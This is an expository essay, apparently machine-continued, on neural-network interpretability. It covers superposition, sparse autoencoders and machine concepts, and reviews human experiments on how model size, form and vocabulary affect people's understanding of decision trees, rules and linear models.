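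The simplest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. Three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other, but they can be 120 degrees apart, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To store an input, the network adds up the directions of the features that are present. To recover a feature, it measures how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction, then replaces any negative result with zero, a standard operation in neural networks called a ReLU.

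| Features present | Stored point | Raw readings | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, the feature that is present shifts the readings of the other two to −0.5, an effect called interference. The ReLU removes this interference when only one feature is present, so recovery is perfect. When two features are present, both come out at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out.

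The arrangement is worthwhile when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together and the network can represent a third feature with little error. Suppose each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others. The expected squared error of the triangle is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each, drop the third and always guess its average value, which has an expected error of *p*(1 − *p*). The two errors are equal at *p* = 1/3. If each feature is present half the time, the triangle's error is more than twice as large (0.56 against 0.25), but if each is present 5% of the time, it is about twelve times smaller (0.004 against 0.048).

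Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions forming a pentagon. Networks without a ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

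A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with *n*, so the number of features a network could represent per dimension grows rapidly with size. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, and found that networks can calculate with features in superposition as well as store them.

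Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, because there aren't enough neurons for every feature to have its own. In the triangle, each of the three features changes the first coordinate. Another of the toy networks had ten features and five neurons. When features were common, each neuron responded to a single feature. When they were somewhat rarer, three neurons kept one feature each, while the other two shared three features. One of these features activated the first of the two neurons, another activated the second, and the third activated both, so each shared neuron responded to two unrelated features. Once the features were rare enough, every neuron was shared.

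A wider network does not necessarily reduce the crowding of features. When there were far more features than dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions also doubled the number of features that the toy network learned, so the number of learned features per dimension stayed the same.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their findings generalise to real networks. Real networks plausibly meet the conditions for superposition, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives as sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once, and tolerance for some interference. But a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls superposition a widely accepted explanation, but cites work showing that polysemantic neurons can also arise from noise or from training that favours sparse activations. Some neurons may also look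 polysemantic because people don't recognise what they respond to as a single thing.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores features as overlapping directions, a reader should look for those directions instead of inspecting neurons. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) recounts how interest in superposition led researchers to the sparse autoencoder. The underlying mathematics of sparse coding dates from the 1990s. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the activations of the first. It learns a dictionary of directions, with many more entries than the layer has dimensions, and rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few entries.

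Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the procedure in two steps. For a list of activations **x**, the encoder computes the strength of each entry *i*:

*f*ᵢ(**x**) = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · **x** + *b*ᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the entries' directions **d**ᵢ in those strengths, plus a constant **c**:

**x̂** = **c** + Σ *f*ᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

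Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(**x**) ‖**d**ᵢ‖

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the use of entries, and λ sets how heavily. Without this penalty, the same activations could be written in endless ways, because the dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions. The penalty favours combinations with few active entries. It includes the length of **d**ᵢ because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

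In the triangle, the activations (−0.5, 0.87) mean nothing to a reader who looks at the two neurons separately. With a dictionary containing the three directions, the reader could rewrite them as "feature 2 at strength 1, features 1 and 3 at zero".

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on any one token (a word or part of a word). Some entries had a clear subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and responded to both text about it and images of it. Such entries can clearly be much easier to label than neurons, although human ratings of them are separate evidence.

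The drawback is that the list of entries is very long. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, but that leaves nearly 12 million that did. Spending one minute on each of those would take one person about a century of full-time work. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that a sparse autoencoder can be orders of magnitude larger than the model it is meant to explain.

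How much the length of the feature list matters depends on the task. A reader who wants to know what one layer represents at one token has at most a few hundred entries to consider, which is still far more than the number of conditions on a path through a small decision tree. A reader who wants to rule out a worrying feature anywhere in the model has to check every entry, and the list has to be complete. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is not. Their reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so a substantial part of what the activations represent may be missing from the list.

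A dictionary entry is also harder to understand from its definition than a constructed variable like *x*₁ − *x*₂. The entry is defined by a long row of weights applied to activations that are themselves hard to interpret, and its label is a guess based on the inputs that activate it.

There is also no one correct dictionary. Researchers have since developed many variants of the method, including some that cover several layers at once. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists duplicate entries, entries that split into narrower ones, and dictionaries that change with the random starting point of training. If two training runs give different dictionaries for the same network, a reader can't treat either as simply the network's own, though the entries may still be useful for a particular purpose.

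### Concepts without words

A dictionary entry is easy to label only if people already have a word for what it responds to. Elhage and colleagues decided against defining features as properties that people understand, because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure nobody has recognised yet.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so machines have some concepts that people lack. Even where a human concept and a machine concept seem to match, they expect closer inspection to reveal differences. A neuron that tracks whether a film review is positive may not track exactly what people mean by sentiment, and calling it a "sentiment neuron" makes the difference easy to overlook. They therefore want researchers to coin new words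 for machine concepts. A good new word would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative, and people could combine it with words they already have.

Hewitt and colleagues take their main examples from games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol, and they suggest that a concept unknown to people may lie behind it. This is weak evidence, since a program can also find a surprising move by applying familiar ideas further ahead than people can. A better example is Schut and colleagues (2023), who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all winners of world titles. This suggests that people can learn some machine concepts that are new to them, at least if they are already experts in the subject.

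One objection is that the gap between models' concepts and ours will close as models improve, since language models already handle many human concepts that earlier systems could not. Hewitt and colleagues reply that systems better than people at a task are likely to widen it. Both seem possible, because training on human text could bring a model's everyday concepts closer to ours while its concepts in chess or chemistry move further away.

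Others would prefer a complete map of a network's features and circuits, with as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such a map could scale to large models, and point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm without understanding it. The worm example shows that a map is not enough, but it doesn't show that new words are what is missing.

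The strongest objection to coining new words is that existing words are sufficient, because people can describe an unfamiliar concept at length. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede that a description may exist for any concept, but reply that it could be too long to use, as if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. This is a good argument for new words, but it supports a more modest claim than the paper's title makes. A reader who lacked the word "odd" could still learn the parity rule from a longer explanation. A new word only helps people who have learned it, by letting them treat the concept as one chunk.

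Their own experiments also fit the modest conclusion. They added new words to Gemma, a language model from Google, by training only the numbers that represent each new word and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One new word made the model much better at writing answers of a requested length, and another made its answers more varied. Both words convey human concepts to the model. Only one experiment went in the other direction, using a word trained to stand for whatever Gemma itself rates as a good answer. Gemma gave answers meant to be extremely good in this sense an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, against 3.2 for answers meant to be extremely not good. The researchers learned from the outputs that Gemma rated refusals poorly and that an answer written to be "good" was effusive and used rich language, and they reported these findings in ordinary English.

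## Timed experiments with smaller and larger models

A new word or variable can shorten a model while making each remaining step harder, so the version with fewer parts may not be easier to understand. Several groups of researchers have tested how size affects understanding by giving people models of different sizes, all small enough to work through in one sitting, and recording how long people took and how often they were right.

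### Decision trees with up to eleven leaves

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) used an online survey of 98 questions about decision trees that sort animals into classes such as mammal, bird and fish. Of the 69 participants, 52 finished: 26 computing students, 19 data mining experts and 7 other IT specialists. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves, and each question in a tree had two to four possible answers. Everyone who finished had answered the same questions, so the researchers could compare each person's performance across trees.

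Four of the tasks were timed:

| Task | What the participant did | Average time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Found the class of an animal from a list of its attributes | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | Worked out which attributes would have to change, or stay the same, to put the animal in a different class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | Checked whether the tree agreed with a statement about a class, such as amphibians | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
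| Discover | Found the unusual property of a few members of a class, such as birds that don't fly | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

Piltaver and colleagues varied the number of leaves and branches, as well as what they call question depth, which is the depth of the deepest leaf a person has to reach to answer the question. Questions about the same four-leaf loan tree can differ in depth. A question about an applicant who missed a payment has a depth of 1, while a question about the applicant with $24,000 of income and no missed payments has a depth of 3.

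Question depth had the strongest effect of the tree properties tested. In 18 comparisons on the classification task, question depth rose by one step while the number of leaves and branches stayed the same. Participants took significantly longer in 13 of these comparisons and rated the question as significantly harder in 16, but they were no less accurate. More leaves also made people slower, but only when the question was not trivial, for example when the answer lay deep in the tree. This makes sense because someone following one path can ignore most of the other leaves. The difference between the two effects was smaller in the validation and discovery tasks, where participants had to look at more of the tree.

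In the explanation task, an answer took one mouse click per level of question depth, which explains part of the effect of depth. The classification task needed only one click at any depth, so it is better evidence of that effect.

When participants rated whole trees instead of answering questions about them, the number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with the average rating across 11 trees, compared with 0.57 for the depth of the tree. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) distinguishes a tree's global complexity, which depends on its overall structure, including the number of leaves, from its local complexity, which is the number of conditions that someone has to check for one case. This helps to explain why the number of leaves mattered so much for the ratings, since rating a tree involves its global complexity, whereas classifying an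 animal mostly involves local complexity.

The researchers also showed participants pairs of trees and asked which was more comprehensible, on a scale from −3 to 3 where 0 meant no difference. On average, participants preferred trees with 4 leaves to trees with 10 by 1.92 points, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54. They preferred diagrams to plain text by 2.31 points, but that figure is probably too high because they had already used that style of diagram throughout the survey. Among trees with nine leaves, they hardly preferred a depth of 2 to a depth of 4 (0.15 points). About as many people strongly preferred two branches per question as three. The researchers didn't check these preferences against response times.

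In the validation task, people were slower and made more mistakes when a statement was negated than when it was positive, even though the tree was the same. This effect was larger than the effects of depth, leaves and branching.

Experience with decision trees also helped, mostly on the harder tasks. Experts and students did equally well at validation, but experts got 96% of the explanation questions right, compared with 83% for students, and 89% of the discovery questions, compared with 64%.

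Piltaver and colleagues chose animals because they wanted a subject that everyone knew, so that unfamiliarity would not distort the results. But people can recognise a bird without using a classification tree, which may partly explain the high accuracy in the classification task.

### Rules about invented aliens

A team at Harvard and Google avoided this problem by inventing a subject that nobody could know anything about. In the experiments of Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, participants saw some observations about an alien, a set of rules describing what it likes to eat, and a recommended meal. They then had to say whether the meal fitted the rules. The rules looked like this:

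```
coughing or checking the news → windy
weekend and windy             → fruit and grains
```

An alien coughing at the weekend should therefore get fruit and grains. A second version replaced the foods with medicines and the settings with symptoms, but kept the logical structure. The researchers wrote all the rules by hand to resemble learned ones.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended the design to three tasks. Besides verifying a recommendation, participants had to choose a suitable one themselves (simulation) and say whether changing one observation would alter the alien's satisfaction with a recommendation (counterfactual).

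In the example above, "windy" is an explicit cognitive chunk because it has a name and its own line. To make it implicit, the researchers would write "coughing or checking the news" wherever "windy" appeared. The table gives the estimated change in response time for each manipulation, in seconds, with the food version first and the medical version second.

| Manipulation | Example | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
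|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | A set of five rules becomes a set of six | +3.8 / +3.3 | +1.0 / +1.2 |
| One more output term | "Fruit and grains" becomes "fruit and grains or dairy" | +1.3 / +1.7 | +1.6 / +2.4 |
| One more cognitive chunk | The rules also depend on whether the alien is "sad", which has its own definition | +8.4 / +4.6 | +5.9 / +6.0 |
| Chunks left implicit | The definition of "windy" replaces the word | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |
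| One more repetition | "Weekend" appears in four rules instead of three | +2.4 / +2.1 | +0.9 / +1.9 |

The effects of chunks, and of leaving them implicit, were statistically significant in both versions of both studies. The other results were less consistent. An extra line added more than three seconds in the first study and about one second in the second, where the effect was significant in only one version. (Lage and colleagues name the food version in their text, but their published p-values point to the medical one.) Repetition was significant only in the food version of the first study. The order of the effects is therefore more reliable than their sizes in seconds.

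Participants in Lage and colleagues' experiment needed every chunk to reach the answer, but they could scan past most of the extra lines. Some of the slowdown from a chunk may therefore come from adding a necessary step, much as an extra question on the path slowed people down more than an extra leaf elsewhere in the tree. This makes it harder to conclude, as Lage and colleagues do, that new concepts burden readers more than extra length.

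The researchers expected explicit names to save time, but readers took longer with them. Lage and colleagues suggest that a reader with an implicit chunk can find the answer in one long line, while a reader with an explicit chunk has to find two lines. The names also had little chance to be useful, because every question was about a different alien and, in the second study, each named chunk appeared only twice in a set of rules. A loan officer who has thought of some borrowers as "overstretched" for years doesn't have to look the word up. The result is a good reason not to coin a name for something readers will use once, but it doesn't show that familiar chunks slow readers down.

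People took longer, but none of the manipulations in the table significantly affected their accuracy in the second study. In the medical version of the first study, extra lines had made people slightly less accurate and extra chunks had made them slightly more accurate. Narayanan and colleagues speculate that some kinds of complexity force people to concentrate. The second study was larger and reproduced neither effect, so neither deserves much weight.

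The instructions largely explain this pattern. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. The rules stayed on the screen, so participants did not have to remember them and could keep checking until they were sure. When the researchers tried time limits in pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply. They also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 452 of 600 people in the first study and 367 of 900 in the second. Complexity therefore made careful people without a deadline slower rather than less accurate, and a busy clerk might well make more mistakes.

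The task did affect accuracy, however. Participants made more mistakes on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, and usually took longer over them. Lage and colleagues think that people first simulated the rules and then did further work to answer the counterfactual questions. Participants also rated the slower explanations as harder to use, but the researchers point out that these online workers were paid a fixed fee, which gave them a financial reason to dislike slow questions.

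### Counting the steps a reader performs

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) looked for a measure that applies to any model, because leaves, lines and weights can't be compared directly. They counted the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on one input, including arithmetic, comparisons and retrievals from memory. They then asked 1,000 people recruited online to work through models by hand and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried.

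Each participant received a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a small neural network. Each input was a set of numbers labelled with letters, so subject knowledge didn't help. For the logistic regression and the network, participants followed a form that set out the multiplications and additions. After working out the output for one input, they had to say what the output would be if one of the numbers changed slightly. They could see their earlier working, but the form had no space for a new calculation.

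| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on either question. With the network, participants did significantly better than guessing on the original input, but not on the changed one. Some of them had evidently done the network's arithmetic correctly without learning how its output depended on its inputs.

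For a decision tree, the number of operations depends on the depth of the leaf reached. In an example from Slack and colleagues, reaching a leaf at depth 5 takes 17 operations, and at depth 10 it takes 32. Each question adds three operations, as the program retrieves a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and makes a comparison. Reaching a leaf at depth *d* therefore takes 3*d* + 2 operations.

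Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, as the researchers had predicted. For trees, accuracy also fell clearly as the number of operations rose, unlike in the survey about animals. This is probably because some paths were longer and because it is easier to make a mistake comparing a number such as −85 with a cut-off than checking whether an animal has feathers.

Accuracy showed no clear trend for logistic regression or networks. The number of operations varied less for these two models than for trees, and the range for logistic regression did not overlap with the range for networks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more steps from the effect of a different kind of model. Participants consistently failed with the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. The researchers did not test any trees or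 logistic regressions that needed that many operations.

The low scores for logistic regression are also partly due to how the researchers presented it. After adding up the total *t*, participants had to calculate 1/(1 + 2.7⁻ᵗ) and answer "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. The result is at least 0.5 exactly when *t* is zero or more, so the researchers could have asked whether *t* was negative and got the same answers without the hardest calculation. Slack and colleagues limit their conclusions to the representations they used. Participants might have done much better with a whole-number points scheme like the lender's.

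### Visible and hidden weights

In all of these experiments, participants had to apply a model. In practice, people more often see a model's prediction and have to decide what to do with it. In four experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 3,800 people in the United States estimated what apartments in New York had sold for, most with help from a model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features (floor area and the number of bathrooms) or eight, and whether participants saw its weights or only its predictions.

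The two-feature model was a weighted sum:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model therefore predicted a price of $1,015,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet. It accounted for 82% of the variation in prices. In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The second experiment repeated this with 750 new people and all prices divided by ten, in case New York prices were confusing. The results were very similar.

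Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing the model's predictions. Their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than that of the other groups, by a rough conversion from the published test statistics. The group that saw all eight weights did worse than every other group, including those that saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, but the result was the same in both experiments.

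People also learned the simple model without being asked to. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each price before seeing the model's prediction. Those with the visible two-feature model gave estimates closer to its predictions, presumably because they had learned how much each bathroom added to the predicted price.

People were better at simulating the simple model when they could see its weights, but they did not follow it more closely. On typical apartments, their estimates were about as far from the model's predictions as those of people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. Participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model. In the first experiment, people who saw the simple model's weights reported more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant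 in the second experiment.

The third experiment measured weight of advice in 1,000 people and again found no significant difference between these two presentations. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference either. The lack of an effect is fairly informative because the researchers made the first experiment large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000.

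**Error detection.** Both versions of the model valued bathrooms without regard to the number of bedrooms, so they overpriced apartments with too many bathrooms. The researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the two-feature model priced at $1,516,000. People who could see the model's weights, including the $350,000 per bathroom, stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who could not, by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third in the second. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in their distance from the prediction, but the people who saw the weights were further from the actual price. People with no model did better on that apartment than people with one.

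Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose that the weights overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the strange combination of rooms. They also considered anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number seen earlier. In the first two experiments, participants could see their own guess at the model's prediction while they estimated the price. People who couldn't see the weights often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout and guessed too low, which may have pulled their final estimates in the right direction. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew there was a model, and the effect of visible weights disappeared.

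The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the overload explanation more directly. The researchers no longer asked participants to guess the model's prediction, and they warned half of them when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, visible weights again made people less likely to correct the model, so anchoring on an earlier guess can't be the whole explanation. With the warning, the difference was no longer significant for either of the two unusual apartments.

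These results fit the overload explanation but don't establish it. If too many numbers distract people, eight visible weights should be worse than two, but the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on error detection. They therefore used only the two-feature model in the fourth experiment, and its two weights and a constant are not much information. The visible formula may also have given people a reason to accept the high price, since three bathrooms at $350,000 each add up to a lot, and the warning may have given them a reason to doubt it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure what people noticed, for example by asking them afterwards how many bedrooms the apartment had.

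Visible weights can still help people who are looking for errors. The researchers knew which apartments the model would overprice because they had looked at its weight for bathrooms. They were searching the model for mistakes, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

The experiments used one kind of model, one subject area and members of the public, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that experts or other models might give different results. Participants may also have found the two-feature model crude, because they could see six facts about each apartment that it ignored. The eight-feature model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, which some participants may have thought was a mistake.

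### Predicting comprehension from the shape of a tree

If the properties of a tree affect how well people understand it, a program could use those properties to choose a tree for them. Piltaver and colleagues proposed two scores for making this choice. One adds up the depths of all the leaves, and the other adds up the number of branches at each question along every path. The scores had correlations of 0.74 and 0.90 with participants' ratings, both lower than the 0.97 for the number of leaves. Unlike a leaf count, though, the scores can give more weight to common cases, which favours trees that settle those cases near the top.

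Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024) learned such a score from data in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*. They used decision trees to train people to recognise cases of suspected cancer that needed further tests, and found that people's understanding of a tree correlated with its characteristics. They then trained a model to predict comprehension from those characteristics and used it to select trees for a second subject, Crohn's disease. People understood the selected trees significantly better and also classified cases better. This is a more demanding test than a correlation within one survey, because the predictions had to carry over to new material. The goal was also different. People had to learn to make the classifications themselves, and a tree with more rules contains more knowledge but is harder to learn.

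Few, if any, studies from 2025 or 2026 seem to have directly replicated the timed experiments, and recent work on algorithms still relies on measures such as the number of leaves and the depth of paths. *Literati* (2026), for example, describes a tree's interpretability as highly sensitive to both. Its algorithm allows more complex questions than ordinary cut-offs, and on one data set it produced a 20-leaf tree that matched the training accuracy of an ordinary 40-leaf tree. The timed experiments give some support for preferring fewer leaves and shorter paths, but they compared trees whose questions were about equally simple, so they don't show how many fewer leaves a tree would need to make up for harder questions.

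Souza and colleagues proposed counting the distinct features on a path. The trees in the experiment by Slack and colleagues used between two and five variables, so a path of ten questions had to test some of them repeatedly. People still made more mistakes as paths grew longer. The number of questions therefore probably matters for simulation even when the number of features is small, though someone who only wants the reason for a verdict could merge the repeated tests.

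### Larger models and open-ended tasks

The largest trees in the animal survey had 11 leaves, the longest sets of rules about aliens had about ten lines, and the apartment model had at most eight weights. Effects within these ranges are weak evidence about models a hundred times larger. At one second per line, a set of 1,000 rules would take an extra 17 minutes per case, but readers would probably give up, start skimming or look for an index long before then. Piltaver and colleagues therefore warn against generalising to large trees. The experiments also cannot identify a maximum size for an interpretable model, because people mostly slowed down gradually, and the point at which they began to fail depended on the task and the instructions.

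Participants also had little time to learn. The animal survey took about an hour, including the ratings, and the alien experiments changed the rules with every question. A loan officer who uses the same tree every day will eventually memorize it, and may then find that tree easier with 30 leaves than a new one with 10. Short experiments measure how hard a model is to read the first time, which matters most to people who will read it only once, such as an applicant who was refused a loan.

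Most importantly, the researchers supplied the questions. Someone who follows a path or fills in a form already knows which case to consider and what would count as an answer. An auditor looking for discrimination in the loan model has to decide which applicants to compare and which differences to worry about, and cannot know when the search is complete. The discovery task in the animal survey came closest to such an audit, because participants had to search the tree for an exception. But they knew that an exception existed and which class it belonged to, and they still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

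## Experiments with different forms and vocabularies

In most of the timed experiments, people read models of different sizes in a single form. Other researchers have kept the model the same, or nearly the same, and changed its layout or wording, which can show whether form and vocabulary matter apart from the model's size.

### Tables, trees and rules

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, binary decision trees, propositional rules and oblique rules in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*. The loan model can take all four forms. As a decision table, it has one column for each type of applicant, and every applicant fits exactly one column. A dash means the answer makes no difference.

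| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | yes | no | no | no |
| Income at least $30,000 | – | yes | no | no |
| Debts below half of income | – | – | yes | no |
| Verdict | refuse | approve | approve | refuse |

The binary tree is the original loan tree, which asks the same three questions in sequence and stops at the first verdict it reaches.

Propositional rules join plain conditions with "and":

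- If the applicant missed no payment and income is at least $30,000, approve.
- If the applicant missed no payment and debts are below half of income, approve.
- In all other cases, refuse.

An oblique rule tests a weighted sum. The lender's points scheme is an example, since it gives 2 points for a clean payment record, 1 for sufficient income and 1 for low debts, and approves applicants who score 3 or more.

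In the experiment, which Lage and colleagues describe as a credit-scoring task, people were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with the other forms. They also voted tables the easiest to use.

One likely reason is that a table puts all the answers to the same question in one row. A reader who wants to know whom the lender refuses can look along the bottom row and find columns A and D. In the tree, they have to find both "refuse" leaves and trace each one back to the top. The oblique rule is the shortest of the four, but readers have to do arithmetic for every applicant and can't easily see that a missed payment always leads to refusal. Tables can get large, though, because every column has a cell for every condition. A tree with 50 leaves and 10 different conditions would become a table of 500 cells, many of them dashes.

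Fürnkranz and colleagues report that participants in the experiment also answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently when the models were larger, although the relationship was weaker in parts of the study. They point out that Huysmans and colleagues did not report what the participants knew about the subject. This omission probably matters more for the effect of size than for the comparison of forms. A participant who knows about lending has that advantage with all four forms if they express the same model. But an experienced lender may group several conditions into one, so a large model could slow them down much less than it slowed these participants.

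Tables do not always do better than other forms. Lage and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Subramanian and colleagues in which people preferred trees to tables for games. A player usually wants to know what to do in one position, so a tree's sequence of questions may be more useful than a table's view of every case at once. That explanation is a guess, and a preference is weaker evidence than accuracy.

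In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) found that people described parts of a model faster and more accurately from an unordered set of rules than from a rule list. One possible reason is that a rule in a list depends on the rules before it. Someone who read only the third rule of the loan list would conclude that low debts are enough for approval even after a missed payment. In the propositional version above, each approval rule includes all its conditions.

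Lage and colleagues object that experiments of this kind usually compare a new method with a competitor and rarely identify which property made the difference. Two learned models may also differ in content, in which case a difference in results can't be attributed to form alone.

### Adding an intermediate concept

A model can also become shorter through a new term, defined once and used several times. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues (2017), in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, tested this with logic programs, which define one relation by means of others. This program defines the relation *p*:

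```
p(X, Y)   if  p1(X, U) and p1(U, Z) and p1(Z, Y)
p1(X, Y)  if  father(X, Y)
p1(X, Y)  if  mother(X, Y)
```

Since "father(X, Y)" means that X is the father of Y, *p1* is "parent" and *p* is "great-grandparent". Without *p1*, the program needs eight rules, one for each combination of fathers and mothers over three generations. Some learning programs invent intermediate relations like *p1*, but they can't give them meaningful names. Schmid and colleagues therefore kept the name "p1" and never told participants that it meant "parent".

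The participants were 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog, a logic programming language. For each of four relations, they answered seven questions, such as whether *p* held between two given people. Each student saw two of the programs with *p1* and two without it. Schmid and colleagues measure a program's length by counting every occurrence of a relation or variable. The table gives the lengths of their programs by this count, along with average scores calculated from their published group averages.

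| Relation | Rules without / with *p1* | Length without / with *p1* | Average score out of 7 | Students who named the relation correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 / 3 | 18 / 21 | 5.7 | 28 of 78 |
| Grandparent | 4 / 3 | 36 / 21 | 5.9 | 50 of 78 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 / 3 | 96 / 24 | 6.2 | 54 of 78 |
| Ancestor | 4 / 4 | 30 / 27 | 4.2 | 32 of 78 |

The extra concept did not help in general. It cut the great-grandparent program to a quarter of its length, but the only sign of a benefit for that relation was an estimated gain of 1.6 points in the hardest condition, where the other names were meaningless too and students were not asked to name the relation until the end. That gain was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09). Students already averaged 6.2 out of 7 on this relation, so they had little room to improve.

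The relation with the longest program had the highest average score, while "ancestor" had the lowest despite its short programs. The definition of "ancestor" refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor), so the reader has to apply it repeatedly without knowing in advance how many times. Program length does not measure this difficulty. But every student saw the four relations in the same order, with "ancestor" last, so fatigue may have lowered its score and practice may have raised the score for "great-grandparent".

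These results are consistent with the experiments about aliens, in which people were no faster when a combination of conditions had its own name and line. An intermediate concept shortens the text but doesn't necessarily reduce the work of applying it. For example, to check whether someone is a great-grandparent, a student has to establish three parental links with either version of the program.

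**Familiar and unfamiliar names.** Half of the design varied the vocabulary. Some students saw "father" and "mother" and a family tree of named people, while others saw "q1" and "q2" and an abstract tree with the same structure. Average scores were higher with the familiar names for all four relations. The advantage was significant only for "grandfather" (an estimated 1.6 points), where it also depended on whether the program included *p1*. For "great-grandparent", the estimate was 1.1 points (p = 0.07).

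This is some of the most direct evidence that naming affects performance, because the two versions have the same rules and the same length. But it doesn't separate the effect of the names from the effect of the knowledge they bring to mind. A student who realises that *p* means "great-grandparent" can count three generations up the family tree and ignore the rules. Real words from a subject the reader knows nothing about would not offer that shortcut.

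Students who could name a relation correctly also answered more questions about it. For "ancestor", they averaged 5.8 points, compared with 3.1 for those who named it incorrectly. To test whether finding a name helped students answer, Schmid and colleagues asked some for a name before the questions and others afterwards. Asking first did not generally raise scores. Perhaps students who understood a program could both name it and use it, or perhaps asking first did not help because many who tried to find a name got it wrong.

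The students' background may also have limited the effects. In a pilot with 16 computer science students with more experience of logic, 13 answered every question correctly, and most could name the relations even when the program used "q1" and "q2". About a third wrote notes on their papers, and some notes showed that they had named the relations before answering, although nobody had told them to.

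### When an explanation helps and when it harms

Giving people a learned rule can help when they cannot find it themselves. Members of the same research group disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in invented chemistry and showed 22 students examples of it. Only one worked out the correct rules. The other 21 averaged 1.8 out of 7 on questions about new cases, then 5.2 after seeing rules that a program had learned from the same examples. Practice can't explain most of this gain, because another 21 students who saw the rules from the start averaged 4.3 on their first attempt.

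In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues ask whether a correct explanation can make people worse at a task. They define the effect of an explanation as people's accuracy after studying it minus their accuracy after learning from examples alone, and they call the explanation harmful if the result is negative.

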